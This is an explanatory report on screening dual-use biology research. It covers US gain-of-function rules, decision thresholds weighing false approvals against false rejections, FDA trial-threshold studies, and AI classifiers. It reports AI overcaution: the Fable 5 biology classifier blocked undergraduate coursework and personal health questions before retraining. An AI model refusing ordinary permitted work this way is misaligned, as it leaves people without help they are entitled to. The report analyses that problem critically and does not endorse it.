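# Designing an AI system that screens dangerous research without systematic overcaution or capture

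## What a research gatekeeper does and the two errors it can make

A research gatekeeper is a person, body or AI system that must approve a piece of research before it can proceed. In American biology, the practice goes back nearly fifty years, to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Most gatekeepers are still committees, but AI systems now do part of the work. Companies that develop chatbots screen users' biology questions with classifiers, which are models that score how likely a request or document is to belong to a restricted category. Classifiers can also score DNA orders and grant proposals.

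Gatekeeping is hard because the dangerous experiment and the valuable one are often the same experiment. Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. (Some writers use the term more narrowly. In Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) it covers pathogen research with results that somebody could turn into a bioweapon.)

A virologist might ask NIH for money to find out which mutations would let a bird influenza virus infect mammals. The answer would help public health agencies decide which wild strains to watch and help vaccine designers prepare. It would also help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) trace a 2017 US rule to contentious experiments of this type. Under the rule, NIH and other agencies had to flag grant applications for research that could produce a new pandemic.

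### One proposal, stage by stage

Today the virologist's application would fall under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could cause one of seven listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or changing the range of hosts it infects, and that could also have significant negative consequences for society.

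Screening begins with the application. Before applying, the virologist must decide and attest in writing whether the work meets the definition, and a university official certifies the application under penalty of law. If the work might qualify, the virologist and a university committee of at least five life scientists write an initial risk-benefit analysis. This analysis serves the same purpose as a classifier's numerical risk score, but it is written in prose.

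A gatekeeper needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The threshold is the estimated probability of danger above which it stops approving research. The policy states its threshold in words, not as a number. Research has the potential for a listed outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and lacks it if they would think the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely. One careful expert could read that as 1% and another as 20%. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls on pathogen research, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive" to "too restrictive".

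If the proposal falls below the threshold, it competes for funding as usual. If it falls above, it is referred, which means that an uncertain case goes to a slower, more expert review instead of being decided at once. If NIH is seriously considering the grant, the virologist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, and these go to a single review body that serves all the federal funders. That body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for emergencies and urgent matters of national security. NIH then decides, and it can approve the grant with conditions, since the plan has to include any changes that would keep the experiment out of the prohibited category.

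Other funders can follow a similar sequence. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), starts with a few yes-or-no questions, so that low-risk work is barely delayed, and reserves detailed assessment for the proposals they flag. In that assessment, the virologist would have to show, among other things, that no safer research could achieve the same public health goals. Comparing existing strains on a computer, or removing functions from the virus instead of adding them, might be enough.

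An appeal would send a rejection to someone other than the people who made it. The U.S. Government policy does not provide for appeals.

The last task is to learn from outcomes. The university committee must evaluate, at least once a year, each funded project that went through federal review. A researcher who finds midway that the work may have become prohibited must stop and report it within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to 25% of "negative attestations", the statements in which researchers declare their work not dangerous. All these checks are meant to find dangerous work that got through, and no comparable audit covers rejected proposals.

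### Who screens, and what each of them can see

Committees and funders screen projects. NIH's draft biosafety policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), names biosafety committees, the ethics boards that protect human subjects, and animal care committees as the three pillars of oversight inside research institutions. People who screen projects have the fullest view of the research, because they have a written plan and know who will do the work and in which laboratory. They also have some weeks to think, and can change the experiment before it happens.

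A journal editor sees the work after the experiment is over, when it is too late to prevent a laboratory accident. The editor can only limit the spread of information. The US policy only suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review for such manuscripts.

Companies that make synthetic DNA check both the sequence ordered and the customer, an approach they still follow from voluntary federal guidance issued in 2010. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the work on that guidance, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group had to address what people were ordering and with what intent. It built lists of worrying sequences to address what people were ordering, where it had more expertise, and did much less about intent.

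AI developers screen requests for help, usually with less information than other gatekeepers have. A question about influenza mutations may come from a virologist, a student or a would-be attacker, and the text can be identical in all three cases. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers require biosafety certification before they give anyone managed access to models with sufficiently dangerous biological capabilities. Certification would give developers some of the information that a grant reviewer already has about an applicant. It would also help address the risk of accidents, which screening for bad intent misses. GovAI expects AI to bring in under-resourced laboratories and hobbyists who mean no harm but lack the training to work safely.

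The AI developer's screen matters more than its thin evidence would suggest, because a chatbot's classifier may be the only gatekeeper for someone designing a biological agent on a computer. The older gatekeepers mostly do not cover computational work. The US policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person, and NTI is still preparing its guidance for such work.

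Most laboratory projects, however, must pass several gatekeepers. Each additional gatekeeper makes it more likely that dangerous work is caught, but also that safe work is stopped. Suppose a project needs approval from four gatekeepers, each of which wrongly stops 5% of safe work, and their mistakes are independent. Together they stop almost 19% of safe projects. If each has only an even chance of catching a dangerous project, such a project gets past all four about 6% of the time. Real gatekeepers copy one another's judgments and share blind spots, so adding more of them has a smaller effect on both kinds of error than these figures suggest.

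### Four outcomes and a clash of terms

However many gates there are, a decision about one piece of research can come out in four ways.

| | Gatekeeper approves | Gatekeeper rejects or delays |
|---|---|---|
| **Research is dangerous** | False approval | Correct rejection |
| **Research is safe enough to proceed** | Correct approval | False rejection |

Delay belongs in the right-hand column because waiting a year sets back a safe project even if it is eventually approved.

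The literature uses "false positive" for both of these errors. A drug regulator tests whether a drug works and is safe, so a false positive (a type I error) is a bad drug that reaches patients. An AI engineer builds a classifier to detect danger, so a false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks. A reader who moves between the two fields can therefore mistake a warning about lax approval for a complaint about needless refusal. The US policy uses "negative" as AI engineers do, since its "negative attestation" is a statement that no danger exists. This report uses "false approval" for letting dangerous work proceed and "false rejection" for blocking or delaying work that was safe enough.

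American oversight of pathogen research has drawn both complaints within a few years. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports critics' argument that the 2017 rule let risky work through. The federal panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It never received the coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that NIH had helped fund. If the critics are right, the worst failure came at referral, before any expert could judge the work.

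The opposite complaint followed in 2025, after a White House order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until new rules were ready. NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, most using common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system. It cited a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the suspensions, although the agency's reviewers considered them safe.

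NIH gave a different account in a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said the order called for a temporary pause on everything that might meet the definition, with final decisions to come later. By its account, staff "inappropriately" decided which projects did meet the definition, and Memoli told them to submit the full list. The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests, because the staff applied a threshold and the leadership replaced it with one close to zero. Treatment Action Group advocates for the field that lost the money, but its main point about the harm of the pause does not depend on anyone's motives. If the reviewers were right about those studies, each month of the pause was a false rejection. The pause was also long. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*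 (2026) kept all research identified as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency's detailed requirements were in place.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good screen will mostly flag safe work if dangerous work is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, so the base rate (the share of proposals that are dangerous) is 0.1%. A screen that catches 95% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones would flag, on average, 9.5 dangerous proposals and 499.5 safe ones. Of those roughly 509 flagged proposals, fewer than 2% would be dangerous.

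In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous work that the screen catches and *f* the share of safe work that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Raising the catch rate *s* from 95% to 100% still leaves just under 2% of flags right. Lowering *f*, the share of harmless proposals flagged, helps far more, but it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% before half the flags were right. The base rate matters as much. If 100 of the 10,000 proposals were dangerous, about 16% of the original screen's flags would be right. Actual AI screens have different error rates, but the same formula applies. GovAI expects AI to increase the volume of biological work, most of it beneficial. If harmless work grows faster than dangerous work, the base rate will fall and a larger share of flags will be wrong.

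The flags are still useful, because a flagged proposal is about 19 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random, while each of the 9,491 proposals the screen clears has roughly a 1 in 19,000 chance of being dangerous. It therefore makes sense to review flagged proposals again rather than refuse them on the flag alone. That review would also delay safe research. If every flagged proposal waited the full 90 days that the US policy allows its review body, the safe ones would lose about 120 years of project time in total.

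Because dangerous proposals are rare, the screen is also hard to check. An auditor who reread a random quarter of the cleared proposals, the most that the US policy permits, could expect to find a missed danger about once every eight years.

### Overcaution and capture

A gatekeeper is overcautious if it rejects more research than would minimise total expected harm, counting the harm of lost or late research. A long list of wrong flags does not prove this. If one missed proposal could start a pandemic and a second review takes a week, 500 unnecessary reviews are worth doing. Refusing all 509 flagged proposals outright is much harder to justify, because some of the lost projects might have led to vaccines or treatments. The American Society for Microbiology makes this argument against the 2026 policy in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign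 collaboration*, warning that the policy defines categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

Overcaution can be an honest mistake about the odds or the stakes. Capture occurs when a gatekeeper's decisions consistently favor a private or political interest over the public interest, and it can produce either error. A university committee that reviews its own colleagues' grants has a reason to approve them, since the university keeps the money, while an agency that answers to a hostile politician has a reason to reject them. A single suspicious decision is weak evidence of capture. Memoli's intervention could have been political pressure on scientific judgment or a literal reading of a presidential order, and only a series of decisions favoring the same side would help show which it was.

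Very few gatekeepers have made such a series of decisions. The main source of evidence is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because it has ruled on new drugs for decades and researchers have studied it more closely than any other gatekeeper of technology. The FDA can make the same two errors as a research gatekeeper, but the comparison is imperfect because the FDA judges finished products on trial data, while a research gatekeeper judges proposed work.

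## Setting the approval threshold

A gatekeeper that aims to minimise expected harm needs three quantities to decide on a proposal. Call *p* the probability that the work is dangerous, *A* the loss from a false approval and *R* the loss from a false rejection. Approving the proposal has an expected loss of *pA*. Rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*, since a rejection does harm only if the work was safe. The gatekeeper should therefore approve when *pA* is less than (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to

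*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If letting dangerous work through is 999 times as bad as stopping safe work, then *A* = 999, *R* = 1 and the threshold is 0.001. With those losses, the gatekeeper should turn down a proposal that is 99.8% likely to be safe, and doing so would not be overcautious.

Only the ratio of *A* to *R* matters, so nobody has to put a price on either error, only to judge how many times worse one is than the other. The reverse also holds: any threshold implies a ratio. A funder that read the US policy's "non-trivial likelihood" as 1% would be treating a false approval as 99 times as bad as a false rejection, and one that read it as 20% would be treating it as only four times as bad. A committee can leave its ratio unstated. The developer of an AI classifier has to enter a number, and so chooses a ratio whether or not anyone has thought about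 it. (Reviewers who expect blame for only one of the two errors will also use a ratio of their own, different from the public's.)

The rule shows how much a screen helps. Take the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, 10 of them dangerous. With no screen, every proposal has a *p* of 0.001, exactly at the threshold, so approving them all and rejecting them all produce the same loss of 9,990. Now suppose the gatekeeper rejects whatever is flagged by the screen that catches 95% of dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It loses 499.5 safe projects and lets through, on average, half a dangerous one, which adds another 499.5 to the loss. The total is 999, a tenth of the loss from either blanket policy.

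### Adding referral

Most gatekeepers have a third option, which is to refer the proposal to experts. Suppose this costs *c* in delay and reviewers' time, and that the experts always get the answer right. Referral then beats approval when *c* is less than *pA*, and beats rejection when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*R*. The gatekeeper should refer when *p* lies between

*c*/*A* and 1 − *c*/*R*.

This is a version of the reject option that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simpler form for two equally bad errors, in which a classifier should abstain when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *A* = 999, *R* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the gatekeeper should refer everything from about 0.0001 to 0.9. This range disappears only when *c* reaches *AR*/(*A* + *R*), or 0.999 here. That is almost the loss of a whole safe project,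 so referral stops helping only when the review is slow enough to kill the project, as a refusal would.

In the example, each flagged proposal has about a 1.9% chance of being dangerous, well inside the range. Referring all 509 adds about 51 to the total loss, while rejecting them adds 499.5, so referral reduces the total from 999 to about 550. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the dangerous proposals that the screen misses, an average of 0.5. Once referral adds little loss, catching more dangerous proposals is the main remaining way to reduce harm.

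Real experts make mistakes, and this changes the result more than one might expect. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests writing the cost of deferring to an expert as a fixed fee plus a charge whenever the expert is wrong. In the notation used here, if experts miss a share *m* of dangerous work and wrongly reject a share *w* of safe work, referral costs

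*c* + *pmA* + (1 − *p*)*wR*.

If the experts' error rates are both 5%, the same as the screen's, the range for referral shrinks to between about 0.00016 and 0.017. The flagged proposals, at 0.019, now lie above that range, so the gatekeeper should reject them without review. An expert exactly as accurate as the screen can only cancel the flag. Clearing a flagged proposal brings its probability of danger back to 0.001, where approval and rejection are equally bad, so the review fee is wasted. Referral becomes worthwhile if the experts miss fewer than about 4.5% of dangerous proposals. If they miss 1%, the upper limit rises to about 0.08. The case for reviewing flagged proposals therefore again depends on the reviewers being better than the screen at spotting danger and not sharing its blind spots.

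*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces expected loss by more than the fee. How the gatekeeper uses the answer matters too. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a medical system in which the software receives a patient's vital signs and the doctor takes the patient's history. Handing the whole case to the doctor discards the software's data, so a model that combines both sources can do better than either alone. A research gatekeeper could likewise give reviewers the screen's score and treat their opinion as further evidence, though reviewers who see the score may defer to it.

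The other weak point is *p*. The gatekeeper has to distinguish a chance of 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 20,000 at the lower end, though precision hardly matters at the upper end, where proposals at 0.93 and 0.99 both exceed a cutoff of 0.9. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown as well. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. One way around this is to limit the share of proposals that are referred. A gatekeeper with enough reviewers for 500 proposals a year then only has to rank proposals by risk. But whoever sets the review budget is still making a choice about *A* and *R*.

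### Pricing the FDA's two errors

The fullest attempt to quantify *A* and *R* for a real gatekeeper comes from drug regulation. The FDA usually holds trials to a one-sided significance threshold of 2.5%, so a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what threshold would minimise expected harm to patients.

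The modelled trial has equal numbers of patients on the drug and on a control treatment. The drug either works, improving the measured outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation, or does nothing except cause side effects. Before the trial, each possibility has a probability of 50%.

To measure the harm from each kind of error, they used the US Burden of Disease Study 2010. For each disease, they added the year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability was, and divided the sum by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gave a severity score between 0 and 1, which they used as the loss per patient from rejecting a drug that works. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For the loss from approving a useless drug, they put the national figures for adverse effects of medical treatment into the same formula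 and got 0.07, which they applied to every disease.

They also counted harm during the trial. Patients who take a useless drug suffer its side effects, and each extra patient per arm delays a good drug for everybody, which they counted as a loss equal to 0.004% of the total loss from rejecting it. They then searched for the combination of trial size and significance threshold with the lowest expected loss.

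| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **US patients** | 22,670 | 3.7 million |
| **Severity score** | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| **Best trial size, per arm** | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| **Best significance threshold** | 27.9% | 1.2% |

The calculation uses the same rule as before. For pancreatic cancer *A* is 0.07 and *R* is 0.71, so *R*/(*A* + *R*) is 0.91, and the regulator should approve the drug unless the probability that it is useless is still above 91% after the trial. The cutoff is this high because a dying patient loses little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer the cutoff is about 40%.

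The best significance threshold for prostate cancer is stricter than the FDA's, even though a 40% cutoff sounds lenient, because the trial is large. Prostate cancer affects 3.7 million patients, so a large trial is worth the wait, and it separates good drugs from useless ones well enough that approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one are both rare. With the prostate trial's 2,414 patients per arm, Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula gives a threshold of about 5% for pancreatic cancer. The gap between 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer is therefore due about as much to trial size as to the severity of the diseases.

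The 27.9% figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that it rises to 51.2% if the drug starts with a 60% chance of working. If the chance were 10% and the trial stayed the same size, their formula would give about 9%. A more basic problem is that they count the full burden of the disease as the harm from wrongly rejecting a drug, as if every effective drug were a cure, although the effective drug in their model has a small effect. If the drug relieved a tenth of the burden, the threshold for the same trial would be about 8%.

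Other assumptions have the opposite effect. The analysis treats every useless drug as harmful, which is described as a worst case. It also takes the supply of drugs as fixed, so it leaves out drugs that companies never develop because trials cost too much. The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These ranges are narrow compared with the differences that result from changing the prior or the value of the drug.

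The study is better evidence that one threshold cannot suit every disease than that the FDA is too cautious overall. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market think tank FEE, cites it as evidence that the FDA "is far too conservative", and the best threshold is indeed looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. But it is stricter for the other five, which include diabetes and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and together account for about three quarters of the cases in the study. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the conventional trial designs they checked would be optimal only for a mild disease with 15,000 to 25,000 patients.

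Later work replaced the burden-of-disease figures with patients' own preferences. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices with different risks and benefits. Their choices were used to estimate how much patients would lose from each error. The best threshold for a trial with 600 patients per arm was 3.2%, and for riskier devices or more risk-averse patients it could fall below 2.5%. Device makers and the FDA paid for the work, and several authors work for them. The makers would gain from a looser standard, but this result supports only a slightly looser one.

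### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft issued in January, would allow this kind of reasoning. It covers trials that combine new data with a prior, a statement of what researchers knew beforehand, to produce a probability that the drug works. A company may set its criterion for success so that an ineffective drug passes no more than 2.5% of the time. It may instead use the probability directly. If a drug is 98% likely to work, the company and the agency decide whether a 2% chance that it does not is small enough for the disease in question. Or the company may choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting the harm of both approving an ineffective drug and not approving an effective one.

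The last option is the threshold formula in regulatory language, but the statistician Witold Więcek pointed out that the FDA describes possible losses in one generic paragraph, and he doubted that anyone could confidently build a trial around it. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, asked the agency to say when such criteria are appropriate (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*). The American Association for Cancer Research asked when the agency would still expect the 2.5% limit (AACR, 2026).

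Viele (2026), who works for a consultancy that designs Bayesian trials, welcomes the draft guidance in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* but notes that the calculation is the easy part. The company and the agency must first agree on the prior and the losses. Because experts hold different views, the agency needs a way to treat companies consistently and to honor its agreements with them when reviewers change.

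Companies also have an interest in the answer. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) say the FDA has made a major break by no longer insisting on the usual error limit when a trial uses substantial prior information. They warn that a favourable prior could bring in optimistic assumptions, and they propose stating the prior openly and letting reviewers see how much it affects the result. Evans and colleagues are more sceptical and fear a loss of objectivity if sponsors supply the priors. Gelman answers in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) that companies already choose much of a trial's design, and that a poor prior is a reason for scrutiny rather than for abandoning the method.

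Informal judgment can also be inconsistent. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications in which the agency's decisions did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning. An explicit threshold at least makes inconsistency visible. The worry about priors applies to research screening because, under the US pathogen policy, the applicant and the applicant's university write the first risk analysis. Whoever runs the gatekeeper should set the losses and the starting probability before seeing the proposal, and use the same ones for every applicant.

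### When the loss could be catastrophic

The FDA can estimate the losses from false approvals and false rejections because many people have taken drugs and many have died of the diseases those drugs treat. Nobody has comparable data on engineered pandemics. As *A* grows, the threshold *R*/(*A* + *R*) approaches zero, and a gatekeeper that applies it literally ends up rejecting everything. If a false approval is a million times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is about one in a million, and no reviewer can tell a proposal with that risk from one with ten times the risk.

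Uncertainty about *A* makes this worse. The formula uses the average, so the least likely and least understood scenario can largely determine the threshold. Suppose a gatekeeper is 99% sure that *A* is 999 but allows a 1% chance that it is a million. The average is almost 11,000, and the threshold drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11,000. With a 10% chance instead, the threshold drops to about 1 in 100,000, low enough to reject even the proposals that the screen in the example cleared.

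There are several replies, and they differ in how much they help.

One way to avoid overcaution is to count only the risk that a project adds. Suppose a pandemic would be 50,000 times as bad as losing the project, and the chance of somebody causing one is 0.050% if the gatekeeper approves the project and 0.049% if it refuses, because most of the relevant knowledge is already published. Let the loss of the project equal 1. If the gatekeeper counts the whole risk, the expected loss from approval is 25, so it refuses the project. If it counts only the added risk, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the loss from refusal, so it approves.

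Comparing a disclosure with what is already available is the right test for a single decision about information, but it is easy to abuse. If each AI developer measures its chatbot against what rival chatbots already provide, every developer can find that its own adds almost nothing, although together they add a great deal. Papers that are harmless individually can also combine into a usable recipe. The test is little help with accidents, because a virus that leaks from one laboratory is no less dangerous if another laboratory has published its sequence.

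A second reply is to set the threshold by severity, as Montazerhodjat and Lo propose for drugs. With *R* = 1 and a perfect review costing 0.1, the rule leads to very different decisions for different kinds of work.

| Loss from a false approval | Approve below, if referral is impossible | Start referring at |
|---|---|---|
| **9** | 1 in 10 | 1 in 90 |
| **999** | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
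| **999,999** | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10 million |

Severity tiers keep the enormous and uncertain *A* for pandemic viruses from setting the standard for plant genetics. They leave the problem unsolved in the top tier, and much then depends on where that tier's boundary lies. Officials who draw it widely can halt more research, as NIH did when it suspended tuberculosis studies in 2025.

Delay is another alternative to outright rejection. A gatekeeper can lift a refusal next year but cannot recall a published method or an escaped virus, so waiting is valuable if better evidence is on the way. In a simple case, let *c* now be the loss from the delay and *g* the chance that the delay produces evidence that settles the question. If the gatekeeper would otherwise approve, waiting is better when *p* exceeds *c*/(*gA*). With *A* = 999 and *c* = 0.1, waiting is justified above a risk of about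 1 in 10,000 if the evidence is certain to arrive, but only above about 1 in 1,000 if the chance of evidence is 10%. If *g* is zero, as when nobody studies the risk during the pause, waiting is never worthwhile.

Refusals are not fully reversible either, since research teams disband and patients die in the meantime. A gatekeeper can sometimes avoid choosing between full approval and refusal by approving a project in stages, starting with computational work or a weakened strain. Montazerhodjat and Lo note similar proposals to replace the single yes-or-no decision in drug regulation with staggered approval.

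The reply that does most to change the mathematics is to count research that lowers the same risk. So far *R* has stayed fixed while *A* grew. But a study of which influenza mutations threaten mammals might help to prevent a pandemic, and in that case the loss from wrongly rejecting it grows along with the size of the pandemic. If *R* is some fraction *k* of *A*, the threshold becomes

*k* / (1 + *k*),

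and *A* drops out. If rejecting a safe project gives up protection worth a thousandth of the catastrophe, the threshold stays at about 1 in 1,000 however bad the catastrophe would be. The decision then turns on whether the project is likely to prevent more harm than it causes, and a very large *A* no longer settles it.

Almost every applicant in the field can claim to be preventing a pandemic, but the protection usually depends on other people acting on the results, by making a vaccine or watching for a strain, whereas an accident can do harm without anyone's cooperation. The gatekeeper should also credit only the protection that safer research could not provide, which is why NTI's guidance requires applicants to address alternatives. For many projects *k* will be close to zero after these deductions, but it still has to appear in the calculation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating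 Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA puts too much emphasis on errors of commission compared with errors of omission. A research gatekeeper that includes catastrophe in *A* but not in *R* builds the same mistake into its calculation.

### Precaution and the problem of a common scale

Supporters of the precautionary principle would not rely on this arithmetic for the worst cases. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe before getting permission.

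The best argument for precaution is that estimates of tiny probabilities are unreliable. Suppose experts put a project's risk at one in a million, but one in a thousand such estimates rests on a serious mistake and the true risk in those cases is 1%. The chance of a mistake alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the experts' figure. Small risks also accumulate. A thousand projects that each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster together carry about a 10% chance of at least one. A drug regulator that approves a bad drug can withdraw it and make better decisions later, but a large enough pandemic might leave no opportunity to make up for the decision that led to it.

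The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that refusal can be catastrophic too. FEE's commentary is subtitled "How the Precautionary Principle Is Killing Patients", and the same complaint applies to pathogen research if a ban leaves the world without a vaccine. The strongest form of the principle would forbid both approving and rejecting the influenza study, because nobody can prove either course safe. The objection is much weaker against the milder versions, which let a gatekeeper ask for more evidence from people who want to make a virus more transmissible, or insist on a safer strain, without demanding proof of zero risk. Under the referral rule, a gatekeeper would already do much of this when *A* is large.

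Another criticism is that the formula *R*/(*A* + *R*) makes sense only if both losses can be measured on one scale, and it is not obvious that pandemic deaths, a delayed treatment and a scientist's freedom to inquire can be. Even within medicine, a common scale produces uncomfortable results. In the disability weights that Montazerhodjat and Lo used, a year of mild anaemia counts as 0.005 and a death as 1, so 200 people with mild anaemia for a year count as much as one death. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that small benefits to many people may have to be weighed against devastating harm to a few, and that patients, companies and regulators would weigh the errors differently. They suggest that an advisory board of patients, doctors, industry and others could estimate the losses, leaving the decisions to the FDA.

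A gatekeeper's decisions imply a ratio between the harm of a false approval and the harm of a false rejection, even if it never states one. If it approves work at a risk of 0.1% and rejects it at 1%, it is acting as if a false approval were between 99 and 999 times as bad as a false rejection. This is a good reason to publish the ratio, but it does not show that the ratio is justified or that the people exposed to the risk would accept it. That problem is most serious for the few projects that could start a pandemic, because they put billions of people at risk and a company or university committee has no special standing to choose for them. For such projects, it is reasonable to have a public body define a narrow category in advance and demand much stronger evidence of safety and benefit, even though no formula can determine exactly how much stronger. Most research carries no such risk, and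 for that research a rough ratio that everyone can see and dispute is better than a hidden one.

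## How well AI screens separate dangerous research from ordinary research

A risk threshold is of little use if the screener cannot tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 10 risk. AI developers rely on classifiers for most of these estimates. One of the most disputed classifiers is the one used with Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked.

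### From written rules to a cut-off

A developer first writes rules for what the classifier should restrict and what it should allow. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. The rules might allow a question about how vaccines work and restrict a request for help making a virus spread more easily. The developer then turns the rules into training data, often by having a language model generate example requests of both kinds, and trains a small, fast model to tell them apart. The classifier scores each new request, and the developer blocks or diverts any that score above a cut-off.

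Mistakes can enter before anyone picks the classifier's cut-off. If the rules don't cover a patient who wants a blood test explained, the training examples probably won't either, and the classifier may flag the question as suspicious at almost any cut-off.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the scores of safe and dangerous requests form two bell curves of equal width that overlap a little, and that one cut-off catches 95% of dangerous requests while wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones, as the screen in the earlier example did. Lowering the cut-off to catch 99% of dangerous requests also raises the share of safe requests flagged to about 17%. Raising it until only 1% of safe requests are flagged cuts the catch rate to about 83%. A better classifier can reduce both errors because it moves the curves apart. If the distance between their centres grows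 by about a fifth, the developer can catch 99% of dangerous requests and still flag fewer than 5% of safe ones.

The share of papers a keyword filter removes can depend heavily on how broad its word list is. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, filtered the same large collection of coronavirus papers with three word lists. The narrowest list removed 0.46% of the papers and the broadest removed 70.40%. Most coronavirus research is unlikely to be dangerous, so the broadest list probably removed many harmless papers.

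To compare classifiers with different cut-offs, researchers often use Youden's *J*, the share of dangerous requests caught minus the share of safe requests flagged. A perfect screen scores 1 and a screen that flags at random scores 0. The measure gives equal weight to a percentage point of either error, which is right only when the ratio of safe to dangerous requests equals the ratio of the loss from a false approval to the loss from a false rejection. The earlier example meets this condition, because 1 proposal in 1,000 was dangerous and a false approval was 999 times as bad as a false rejection. The total loss there is 9,990 × (1 − *J*). If false approvals caused a much larger loss, a screen with a lower *J* could be the better choice if it missed fewer dangerous requests.

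### The Fable 5 biology classifier

When Fable 5's biology classifier fired, the system passed the request to a less capable model (Opus 5, by August) rather than refusing outright. Users saw this as a "fallback". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and significantly help a would-be weapon maker. The company had therefore launched the model with a deliberately broad classifier, expecting many false rejections.

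Users quickly ran into false positives, as the filter flagged undergraduate coursework and questions about people's own health. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. It also quoted a joke that the model would not explain how babies are made.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and outside experts. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. On August 7 it announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. Fable 5 would now usually help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or learn biology, and would give doctors more support. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for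 much of their work. The company also kept a safety margin, which means the classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

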